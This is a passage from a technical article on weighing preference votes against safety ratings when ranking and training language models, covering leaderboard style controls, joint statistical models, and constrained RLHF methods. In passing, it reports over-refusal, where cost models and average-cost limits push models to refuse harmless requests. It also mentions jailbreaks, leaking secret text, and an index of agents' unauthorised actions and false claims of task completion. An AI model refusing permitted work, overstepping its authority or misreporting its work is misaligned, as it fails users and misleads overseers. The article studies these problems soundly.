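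Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies similar controls to a leaderboard built into a chat application. Users are occasionally asked to compare their current model's answer with another model's. The baseline fit includes a term for whether a model is the user's current one and an intercept that can absorb an advantage for one side of the screen. Scale AI then adds terms for differences in length, formatting and loading time.

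Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals and 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. With all the controls applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone lifted o3 from ninth to fifth, because it often returned plain text, but with all the controls it was ninth again.

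Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. When the fit controlled only for loading time, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that extended thinking helps on difficult prompts. Some of the delay therefore comes from work that improves the answer, so controlling for loading time can remove a real advantage as well as users' bias toward slower answers.

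Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes more recent controls. In March 2026, Arena started turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted these votes since May. Two new biases appeared, with voters favoring the answer on the left and models having an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Neither feature measures the quality of an answer, so there is little reason to object to removing its effect.

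Style may affect votes differently from one use to another. In August 2025, Arena made the standard Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

### The trap in controlling for safety

Style control includes length as a feature in the regression so that its contribution is removed from the models' scores. Putting safety ratings in the same regression in place of length would remove the contribution of safety, which is the opposite of a safety adjustment. θ would then reflect how often a model would win if both answers had the same safety rating.

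Suppose A and B win equally often, A's answers are one point safer on average, and γ is 0.8. A's safety advantage contributes 0.8 in the regression, so to fit the even win rate, A's score must be about 0.8 lower than B's, or 139 points on the Elo scale. An analyst who published these scores as "controlled for safety" would rank A below B because A is safer.

To obtain a safety-adjusted score, the analyst has to add safety back:

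adjusted scoreᵢ = θᵢ + w·s̄ᵢ

where s̄ᵢ is the model's mean safety rating and w is the chosen weight. In the example, the weight has these effects:

| Weight added back (w) | A's lead over B | How much safety counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | Not at all |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | Half as much as voters count it |
| 0.8 | 0 | As much as voters count it |
| 1.2 | +0.4 | Half as much again |

A raw Bradley-Terry score already includes the weight that voters give to safety. Adding 0.4 points per safety point to the raw scores therefore has about the same effect as adding 1.2 points per safety point to the net scores. Anyone who publishes a safety weight should state which kind of score it applies to. The regression cannot determine what the weight should be, because γ measures only how much voters cared about safety.

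This problem can be serious in clinical data, where safety ratings strongly predict votes. In the earlier example of 100 cases, A beat B by 56 votes to 44 because its answers were better organised, although B's answer was safer more often. Adding a feature for which answer is safer raises A's lead from 0.24 to about 0.68. The regression predicts that A would win 66% of the votes if the two answers were equally safe.

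Part of that increase would occur even if the models were equally safe, because adding any strong predictor to a logistic regression stretches the gaps between scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and each model has the safer answer, by one point, in half the cases. If clinicians prefer the safer of two otherwise equal answers 93% of the time, γ is about 2.6. To match A's 60% win rate, the gap between the scores then has to be 1.33, with A winning 98% of the cases where it is safer and 22% of the others. That is more than three times the gap of 0.405 in an ordinary fit, although neither model is safer overall. An analyst comparing two such fits should use each to predict win rates on the same set of cases rather than compare the scores directly.

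Elhassan and colleagues regressed votes on differences in safety ratings. They did not include a score for each model, so their regressions explain votes but do not rank models. They also added a reversed copy of every comparison, with the winner swapped and the sign of each difference changed, which cancels any advantage for one side of the screen. An analyst could add model scores to the same regression, but the confidence intervals would have to reflect the original number of votes because the copies contain no new information.

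The estimate of γ also depends on who gave the ratings. In the clinical study, the same people voted and rated, so the estimate would include any influence of their votes on their ratings.

### Controlling for surface features instead

The analyst can also leave safety out of the regression and control only for features that should not count. Each model's score then includes whatever safety contributed to its wins. The analyst doesn't have to choose a safety weight, but safety affects the score only as much as it affected the votes.

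Length is the clearest candidate for a control in the clinical study, because clinicians preferred longer answers and longer answers failed more often. Controlling for length might therefore make the ranking safer by lowering models that win with long answers. But on other questions, the longer answer may be the one that includes a warning, and the control would penalise that answer.

Completeness and clarity are poor controls for a safety ranking because controlling for them would remove part of what the ranking is meant to measure. The analyst should decide which features to control for before seeing how each one changes the ranking. Otherwise, the choice could favor a particular model.

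### One hidden quality behind rankings and ratings

A joint model assumes that each item has a true quality that produces both the rankings and the ratings, with separate random errors, rather than using the ratings to explain the votes. In *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, Pearce and Erosheva (2022) developed such a model for grant panels whose members score every proposal and then rank their favorites. They describe it as the first statistical model to combine the two kinds of data without converting one into the other.

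In their Mallows-Binomial model, each proposal j has a quality pⱼ between 0 and 1, where lower is better. A judge gives it a whole-number score xⱼ from 0 to M. The probability of a judge's ranking and scores is

P(ranking, scores) = [exp(−λd) / ψ] × ∏ⱼ C(M, xⱼ) pⱼ^xⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^(M − xⱼ)

The first part is the Mallows model for rankings, in which the consensus is the order of the qualities pⱼ and d is the number of pairs that the judge ranks the other way round. Judges follow the consensus more closely when λ is larger, and ψ makes the probabilities add up to one. With three proposals and λ = 1, a judge reproduces the consensus 49% of the time and reverses it completely 2% of the time.

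The second part is a binomial distribution for each score, with a mean of M·pⱼ. Since pⱼ appears in both parts, its estimate depends on both rankings and scores. Scores show how far apart two proposals are, while rankings can separate proposals with equal scores. A judge who scores every proposal harshly can also still rank them correctly.

In Pearce and Erosheva's model, judges may contradict themselves, and one group can provide the scores while another provides the rankings. Pearce and Erosheva assume only that the scores and rankings reflect the same true quality. This is the assumption most likely to fail when combining preference and safety.

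The model also has practical limits, which Pearce and Erosheva set out to remove in *Modeling Preferences* (2023). The model needs a complete ranking or a list of top choices from each judge, so it cannot use votes between two answers. It does not allow for groups of judges with different tastes, and it violates Luce's rule that other options should not affect the odds of choosing one item over another.

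Its successor, the BTL-Binomial model, replaces the Mallows part with a Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(p_B − p_A)))

The Bradley-Terry score is now −λp, so the ratings determine its zero point. On the clinical scale from −2 to +2, one rating point is a quarter of the range of p, which changes the log-odds by λ/4. With λ = 10, a model whose mean rating is 0.4 points higher than another's wins 73% of their contests. The fit estimates λ from the data and applies the same value to every pair of models, so in this fit a model can't be much better liked than its ratings imply.

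Pearce and Erosheva simulated a conference with 50 reviewers and 50 papers. The joint BTL-Binomial model recovered the true order of the papers better than average ratings did in every condition, and its advantage was largest when papers had few reviews or the rating scale was coarse. The data were generated from the same model, so rankings and ratings reflected the same quality by construction. The simulations therefore don't show how well the model works when rankings and ratings reflect different qualities.

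In a real panel of 17 reviewers and 25 proposals, only one reviewer's ratings and rankings were fully consistent. Fitting the model to this panel put 16 reviewers in one group and the remaining reviewer in another. Such groups could help find raters who care more about safety than others do. But the model still assumes that votes and ratings within each group reflect the same quality, so groups do not help when the same clinician prefers one answer but considers another safer.

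### What a joint model does with conflicting signals

If votes and safety ratings favour different language models, a joint model treats the disagreement as error and fits a compromise, so the ranking depends partly on how much data there is of each kind. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, but B has a mean harmlessness rating of 1.4 and A has 1.0, and data from other models have fixed λ at 10. With ten ratings per model, the BTL-Binomial fit ranks A first and predicts that it will win 58% of the votes. With 100 ratings per model and the same means, the fit ranks B first by a small margin.

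A joint model weights votes and ratings by how informative they are about the common quality they are assumed to measure. This differs from a safety weight, which represents how much safety matters to the user relative to popularity. A hospital's safety weight, for example, should not depend on how many ratings it could afford. More data should make the estimates more precise without changing that weight.

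The binomial distribution raises another problem for safety. It has only one parameter for each item, so the mean rating determines the predicted failure rate. If each language model is one item and its clinical ratings are shifted to a scale from 0 to 4, the published means imply these failure rates for harmlessness:

| Model | Mean rating | Failure rate implied by the binomial | Actual failure rate |
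|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 7.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.16 | 3.1% | 5.0% |

The binomial predicts close to the observed number of failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fewer than half of GPT-OSS's. The two models' means differ by only 0.10 points, and almost all of the difference in risk is in the lower tail. Pearce and Erosheva recommend checking whether the binomial fits, and suggest that a poor fit may mean the model assumes the wrong number of groups among the judges. In the clinical data, a mixture of easy and difficult cases could also cause a poor fit. An analyst who cares about failures should model their probability directly instead of inferring it from the mean.

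### Why the approach works for image quality

Researchers who study image quality have a better case for assuming a common scale. In *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) merged four datasets with more than 4,000 images in total. The datasets used different rating scales, so the researchers collected new comparisons between images from different datasets and fitted comparisons and ratings together.

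They measure quality in units where a gap of 1 means that 75% of observers prefer the better image and a gap of 2 means that 91% do. These figures come from the normal curve that Thurstone used. To convert an average rating π into this unit, they use a straight line:

r = a·π + b

Each dataset has its own a and b, plus a third parameter for how noisy its ratings are compared with its comparisons. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested several more complicated curves and found that a straight line described the relationship well.

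They also chose one kind of quality to measure before combining votes and ratings. They distinguish an image's beauty, whether a viewer can see a difference between two images, and how badly noise, blur or compression has damaged an image. Their dataset covers only damage, and the metrics they study compare each image with an undamaged original. Observers who choose between two images are therefore answering nearly the same question as observers who rate one. A straight line relating the choices to the ratings would have had little meaning if the choices had been about beauty and the ratings about damage.

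The same check can be done for language models by plotting their Bradley-Terry scores against their mean safety ratings. For the 12 models with published results in the clinical study, the correlation between preference score and mean harmlessness is about −0.07. The sample is small and the models were not all tested on the same cases, but the plot shows no sign of the straight line that a common scale requires.

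In single votes, however, clinicians nearly always preferred the answer they rated as safer when the ratings differed, so a joint model of individual answers to one question might work reasonably well. A joint model is harder to defend when it gives each language model a single quality value across all questions, because so many votes are between answers with equal safety ratings.

### When preference and safety need separate scales

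One scale is appropriate if votes and ratings both measure overall quality, for example when raters choose the better answer and also grade each answer's general usefulness. Preference and safety need separate scales if a model can reliably do well on one and badly on the other. Sampling noise can produce the same pattern in a small study, but only a real difference between the signals persists as data accumulate.

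An analyst can test this by fitting the one-quality model and comparing its predictions with votes and ratings that the fit did not use. If it consistently predicts too few wins for popular models with poor safety ratings, one scale is not enough. A model with two scales could use the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for votes and a separate equation for ratings:

safety rating = φᵢ + hᵣ + e_c + error

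Here φᵢ is the language model's safety score, hᵣ is how lenient the rater is, and e_c is how easy the case is. Unlike a simple average, the last two terms keep a harsh rater or a difficult set of electrocardiograms from directly lowering a model's safety score. This works only if raters and cases overlap enough to connect the models. An equation of the same form can model failures, with the log-odds of a failure in place of the rating. Some training methods similarly separate helpfulness from harm by learning a signal for each.

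The two scales can still share information if the analyst allows θ and φ to be correlated across models and estimates the correlation ρ from the data. The scales reduce to one when ρ = 1, and votes provide no information about safety when ρ = 0. Between these values, a model with many votes and few safety ratings gets a safety estimate that depends partly on its popularity. This can improve predictions on average, but it raises the safety estimates of popular models before anyone has tested them thoroughly. A hospital may reasonably set ρ to zero and accept a wider interval until it has more ratings.

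Arena keeps a similar separation on its site. In October 2026, it introduced an Alignment Index with its own leaderboard. The index is based on sessions in which models work as agents, and it measures failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task.

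## Separate helpfulness and safety signals in training

Developers use preference votes to train language models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, which is a language model altered to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the reward R. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to answers instead of language models. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

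This training can turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a polished answer with a wrong dose to a plain one with the right dose, and the language model starts out giving each answer half the time. The fitted rewards then differ by 0.405. With β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds by exp(4.05), or about 58, and the trained model gives the wrong dose 98% of the time. On a leaderboard, the same votes would produce a gap of only 70 Elo points.

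### Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

When an annotator picks the better of two answers, the vote doesn't record how much safety influenced the choice, so a reward model trained on such votes can't separate safety from helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had 70 annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately. They first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violations. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

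One example prompt is a request for instructions on becoming a serial killer. The response that gives instructions ranks higher for helpfulness because it is more complete and better organised, but the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and is the only response labelled safe.

Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of single overall preferences. Separate questions seem to make the task clearer, though 66.5% is still not high when random answers would match half the time. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the overall preferences in the conventional way, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

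### A cost scale with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues fit an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness comparisons. For harm, they fit a cost model C that treats the more harmful answer in each pair as the winner, so more harmful answers get higher costs.

If these costs are fit using only comparisons, they have no meaningful zero, just like Bradley-Terry scores, so requiring them to stay below zero would be arbitrary.

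The safety labels fix the zero. Imagine a virtual answer y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to 0. An unsafe label for an answer y then amounts to a judgement that y is more harmful than y₀. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley-Terry formula gives this judgement the probability

P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y))

A safe label is the opposite judgement, with probability σ(−C(y)). If s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, both probabilities equal σ(s·C(y)). For each pair, the fit therefore maximises the sum of three terms:

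ln σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) + ln σ(s_w·C(y_w)) + ln σ(s_l·C(y_l))

where y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one. Nobody has to write y₀, because only its cost enters the formula.

Suppose annotators labelled both answers in a pair safe. Costs of 3 and 1 fit the comparison as well as costs of −1 and −3. But the higher costs give the two labels probabilities of 5% and 27%, while the lower ones give them 73% and 95%, so fitting the model favours the lower costs. The virtual answer works like an extra competitor that has a fixed score and is compared with every answer. An analyst comparing language models on safety could use the same method to mark an acceptable level on the resulting scale.

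Dai and colleagues trained one cost model on data from all their training rounds. On test data, it gave 86% of answers a cost with the correct sign and ordered 70% of pairs correctly. The sign errors, which affect about one answer in seven, limit any training method that relies on such a model.

The formula above includes both answers' labels every time it includes a pair, so five answers to one prompt contribute ten comparisons and 20 label terms. If all five answers are safe, each label pushes down a cost of zero or more at least as strongly as a comparison can push up the highest cost, so the best fit keeps all five costs below zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels, because five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. A safe answer might then get a positive cost merely for being a little more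 harmful than other safe answers. This objection applies to a fit that counts each label only once.

### The constraint and its multiplier

Separate signals were already in use by 2023. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, write that some earlier systems added the outputs of two reward models, while others, including Llama 2, used the safety model as a constraint. Safe RLHF made the constraint a formal part of the training problem.

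Ideally, the language model would earn the highest average reward while every answer's cost stayed at or below zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrain the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

Here d is a margin that the developer chooses. Training then scores each answer as R − λC, where the multiplier λ acts as a safety weight. The training program adjusts λ as it goes:

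ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average C + d)

where α sets the size of the steps. While the average cost is too high, the bracket is positive and λ rises. Once the language model meets the constraint with room to spare, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. If λ = 1 and α = 0.1, for example, λ rises to 1.22 when the bracket is +2 and falls to 0.82 when it is −2.

Consider a language model that gives one of two answers to a question, each half the time before training. Answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Answer B is more appealing but harmful, with a reward of 3 and a cost of +1. With β = 1, the formula for the ideal result gives:

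| λ | Share of harmful answer B | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | +0.46 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.46 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.91 |

With d = 0, λ settles at 0.5 during training, the weight that meets the limit the developer chose for the average cost.

### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Human annotators found that the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model, Beaver-v3, gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

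The Safe RLHF paper compared its adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less put too little emphasis on harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more put too little on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

A fixed weight might still do as well as the multiplier. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that in the ideal case the constrained problem reduces to finding a single value of λ. A developer who knew that value in advance could keep it fixed and reach the same solution. Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a better one may lie there. The practical advantage of the multiplier is that developers don't have to train a new model for each candidate weight.

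Dai and colleagues also tested whether labels alone are enough by replacing the cost model with a classifier trained only on the safe and unsafe labels. Harmlessness improved much less, so the comparisons seem to carry useful information about degrees of harm. Dai and colleagues discuss removing the labels only in theory. Without labels, the cost model has no meaningful zero to use in adjusting λ, so the method becomes training with a fixed weight.

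### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

In the example with two answers, λ stops rising when half of the answers are still harmful, because each safe answer's cost of −1 cancels a harmful answer's cost of +1 and the constraint is satisfied. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A mean safety rating is a poor substitute for a failure rate for the same reason.

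A stricter margin helps, but how much depends on the cost of the safe answers. With d = 0.9, λ has to rise to about 2, which reduces the share of harmful answers to 5%. But if answer A is an extremely cautious refusal with a cost of −10 instead of −1, its low cost offsets the harmful answers in the average. Even with λ = 0, the average cost is about −2, well within the limit. So λ falls towards zero, and the language model gives the harmful answer 73% of the time.

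Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a language model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it with a constraint on average cost did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), which is called rectification. Costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which satisfies the constraint, but rectification changes them to 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 violates it. The rectified average is zero only if no answer has a positive cost.

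During training, RePO scores safe answers on helpfulness alone and subtracts a penalty from the scores of unsafe ones. The penalty weight, λ, can rise up to a set maximum but never fall. In the example, answer A keeps its reward of 2 however low its cost is, while B gets 3 − λ. At λ = 5, the share of harmful answers is 1.8%.

Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two language models:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers with cost at or below 0 | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
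|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama has an average cost well below the limit, but 23% of its answers have a positive cost. RePO reduces that share to 9%, and its average reward rose slightly on both models, whereas Safe RLHF's fell. The cost model used to measure these costs also guided RePO's training, so the results may make RePO look safer than it is. GPT-4 also rated RePO safer, though it judged partly different prompts and rated many more answers unsafe. Limiting the cost of every answer still relies on an accurate cost model, and neither trained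 model kept all its answers within the limit.

### Guarantees about the average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues address a different weakness. A developer measures the average cost on a sample of answers, and the true average may be higher. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final safety test. It calculates an upper bound on the true average,

upper bound = sample mean + t × standard deviation / √m

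where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. To make a pass more likely, training also has to satisfy a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint.

For example, suppose a model's sample mean is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 6. With 400 test answers and 90% confidence, the bound is −0.11 and the model passes. With 100 answers, the bound is +0.27 and the model fails because the evidence is too weak.

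The guarantee covers only the average cost. A model whose answers alternate between costs of −10 and +5 passes the same test with 100 answers, because its bound is −1.5, even though half of its answers are harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. This assumption fails when people deliberately look for prompts that defeat the safety training.

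In 30 trials with a small model, Chittepu and colleagues found that HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the constraint. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is the method's guaranteed upper limit. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25, a lead of borderline statistical significance.

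A more basic problem with HC-RLHF's cost model is that Chittepu and colleagues fit it only to comparisons, without safety labels, but keep zero as the limit. Without the virtual answer, that zero is arbitrary, and moving it can turn a pass into a failure. Their test can therefore be statistically sound without showing that the average answer is safe.

### Fixed penalties

Pandit and colleagues make the opposite choice and train their cost model on labels alone. It gives each answer a cost between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the answer is unsafe. Their method, CS-RLHF, then maximises

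average R − λ·max(average C − d, 0)

with λ fixed and d now the highest acceptable average cost. The penalty disappears once the average is within the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 100, the ideal solution can exceed the limit by at most 0.1, because a larger violation would cost more than any gain in reward could repay. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by trial and don't use the range of rewards to set it, so this guarantee need not cover the models they trained.

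Although the penalty is rectified, it applies to the average cost and not to each answer, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle. Their cost scale limits the offsetting because, unlike Safe RLHF's scale, it doesn't go below zero. If the average cost is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or higher.

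Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including some jailbreaks, which are designed to get around safety training. CS-RLHF won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. Pandit and colleagues report a much larger advantage on a separate set of 120 jailbreak prompts, where CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to CS-RLHF's own cost model.

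The human result also seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that a label-only classifier works poorly. The two studies differ in their training data, penalties and cost models, so they don't settle whether comparisons are worth collecting. A direct test would train with labels alone, comparisons alone and both together, keeping everything else the same.

### Cheaper ways to use two signals

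Safe RLHF requires a reward model, a cost model and the language model being trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model. In the formula for the ideal result of training, an answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, so the reward can be calculated from the change in probability. Developers can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities.

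With two signals, this is difficult because nobody has compared answers on R − λC, only on helpfulness and harm separately. Du and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first train a language model on the helpfulness comparisons and read the rewards from its probabilities. They then train a second model on the harm comparisons, using these rewards to work out how much of each change in probability should come from cost. The simplest version of their method, PD-DPO, fixes λ at a value from 1 to 4. Another version adjusts λ with an existing cost model, and less than an hour of this extra training improved the results considerably.

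Both versions of PD-DPO did worse than Beaver-v3 on the test prompts from the Safe RLHF project. They did better than every other method in the comparison on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The judges were Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which may favor Beaver-v3. PD-DPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory.

A developer can also use the two signals without training the language model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues propose LARA, which generates several answers to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest R − λC. To set λ, LARA first samples answers to a small set of prompts. Raising λ never increases the average cost of the chosen answers, so a binary search can find the right value. Chittepu and colleagues report that choosing among complete answers performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

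This makes policy changes easy, since a hospital with a stricter limit needs only a new λ. However, LARA constrains only the average, as Safe RLHF does, so some answers can remain harmful even when calibration succeeds. It also can't help when every answer generated for a prompt is bad, and λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

### The opposite failure

A language model can reduce its cost by refusing more often, including when the request is harmless. A limit on average cost encourages this, because refusals of harmless requests can offset harmful answers elsewhere. Peng and colleagues warn that the same model can end up too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others. RePO removes this incentive by not rewarding the model for making a safe answer even safer. Safe RLHF reduces it by lowering λ when the average cost is well below the limit.

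Neither remedy works if the cost model misclassifies harmless answers as harmful. Pandit and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Human judges counted 221 correct non-refusals among Safe RLHF's answers, but scoring the same answers with Safe RLHF's cost model gave only 18. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, the cost model classified only 94 of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, although people judged at least 714 safe. Training against such a cost model would penalise hundreds of acceptable answers.

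Peng and colleagues, however, found that a cost model from the same project accepted 91% of Safe RLHF's answers. Differences in the prompts, the version of the cost model or how the researchers converted its scores may explain much of the gap. The XSTest figures also describe the cost model's judgement, not how often the trained language model refuses.

Pandit and colleagues' own labels could encourage excessive caution too. The researchers label an answer unsafe if it contains information that someone could misuse, whatever the user's purpose. Under that rule, a pharmacist who asks about lethal drug interactions gets the same treatment as someone planning a poisoning. One of their examples of a safe answer is that laundering money through a business is impossible because it is illegal. That answer is false, so it would fail on accuracy under the clinicians' rubric, though it would do well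 on harmlessness.

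## Choosing how much safety should count

A developer can train a language model to behave differently, but a hospital usually has to choose among finished models. To do so, it needs a rule for weighing preference against safety. Four common rules differ mainly in whether a high preference score can make up for poor safety:

| Rule | How it ranks models | Can high preference make up for low safety? |
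|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds preference and safety after multiplying safety by a weight | Yes, without limit |
| Distance to an ideal point | Measures how far each model is from a perfect score on both | Yes, up to a point |
| Minimum threshold | Removes models that are not safe enough, then ranks the rest by preference | Not below the threshold |
| Strict priority | Ranks by safety and uses preference only to break ties | Never |

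### A weighted sum on the clinical data

The clinical study's harmlessness failure rates show how a weighted sum works. The results are only an illustration, because the models did not all see the same cases. If θ is a model's Bradley-Terry score and F its failure rate in percent, the combined score is

score = θ − w·F

The safety weight w is the amount of preference score that the hospital would give up to avoid one failure in every 100 ratings.

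Only three of the 12 models with published results can come first if safety has a weight of zero or more: GPT-OSS 120B (preference score 0.82, failure rate 18.0%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.73, 7.2%) and DeepSeek-Chat (0.41, 5.0%). Each of the other nine has a lower preference score and a higher failure rate than at least one of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. Decision analysts call such options dominated. According to *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), which applies decision analysis to choosing a language model, removing them before weighting the rest is standard practice.

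GPT-OSS leads Gemini by 0.09 in preference but fails 10.8 points more often, so the two draw level at w = 0.09/10.8, or about 0.008. Gemini leads DeepSeek by 0.32 and fails 2.2 points more often, so they draw level at w = 0.32/2.2, or about 0.145. Gemini therefore comes first at any weight between these two values:

| Safety weight | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
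| 0 | **0.82** | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | −0.08 | **0.37** | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | −2.78 | −0.71 | **−0.59** |

GPT-OSS falls to third of the 12 models at a weight of 0.05 and to seventh at 0.20.

These weights are easier to judge when converted to win rates. When two models are almost evenly matched, a small change in log-odds changes the win rate by about a quarter as much. At a weight of 0.145, one percentage point of failure therefore counts as much as about 3.6 points of win rate, compared with only 0.2 points at a weight of 0.008. If the cases had been comparable, a hospital could have justified choosing GPT-OSS only by giving safety failures very little weight.

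The preference scores are uncertain, so the switching weights are too. If we treat the published score intervals as independent and the failure rates as exact, the first switch could lie anywhere from zero to about 0.02, and the second from about 0.08 to 0.21. A hospital with a weight of 0.05 would still choose Gemini, but one with a weight of 0.15 can't be sure whether Gemini or DeepSeek is ahead.

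A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose another model has a preference score of 0.50 and a failure rate of 6%. Neither Gemini nor DeepSeek dominates it, but at every weight at least one of them has a higher weighted sum. A hospital that wanted the best-liked model with a failure rate below 6.5% would choose it.

### Distance to an ideal point

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, wanted a ranking that rewards language models for doing well on both safety and performance. They express both as scores from 0 to 1 and measure how close each model comes to the ideal point (1, 1). With x for performance and y for safety, the combined score is

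1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

They compare this with the simple average and with the root mean square, which squares the two scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. The three methods treat an uneven model and a balanced one differently:

| Performance, safety | Simple average | Root mean square | Ideal-point score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

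The averages are equal, but the straight-line distance to (1, 1) is 0.51 for the uneven model and 0.42 for the balanced one. The root mean square ranks the uneven model higher, the opposite of what Li and colleagues wanted.

Under the ideal-point method, the trade-off between safety and performance depends on the model's scores. For the model at (0.9, 0.5), a small gain in safety counts five times as much as an equal gain in performance, because the safety score is five times as far from perfect. For the model at (0.7, 0.7), the two gains count equally.

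High performance can still partly make up for poor safety. A model with perfect performance needs a safety score of at least 0.58 to match the balanced model's combined score of 0.70. With a safety score of zero, it would still get a combined score of 0.29, so the method doesn't disqualify even a completely unsafe model.

The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 0.5 for performance and 0.9 for safety gets the same 0.64 as a model with these scores reversed. In a hospital, the first model might be unimpressive but harmless, while the second might be popular but give dangerous advice. Because the formula rewards balance between the two scores, a user who cares more about safety has to give it more weight.

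The first release of Libra-Leaderboard covered 26 models from 14 organisations, using 57 sets of safety tests. Average safety ranged from 0.90 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.55 for an early version of Mistral 7B. But scores varied widely between tests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 0.25 on a test of whether users could make it reveal text it should keep secret.

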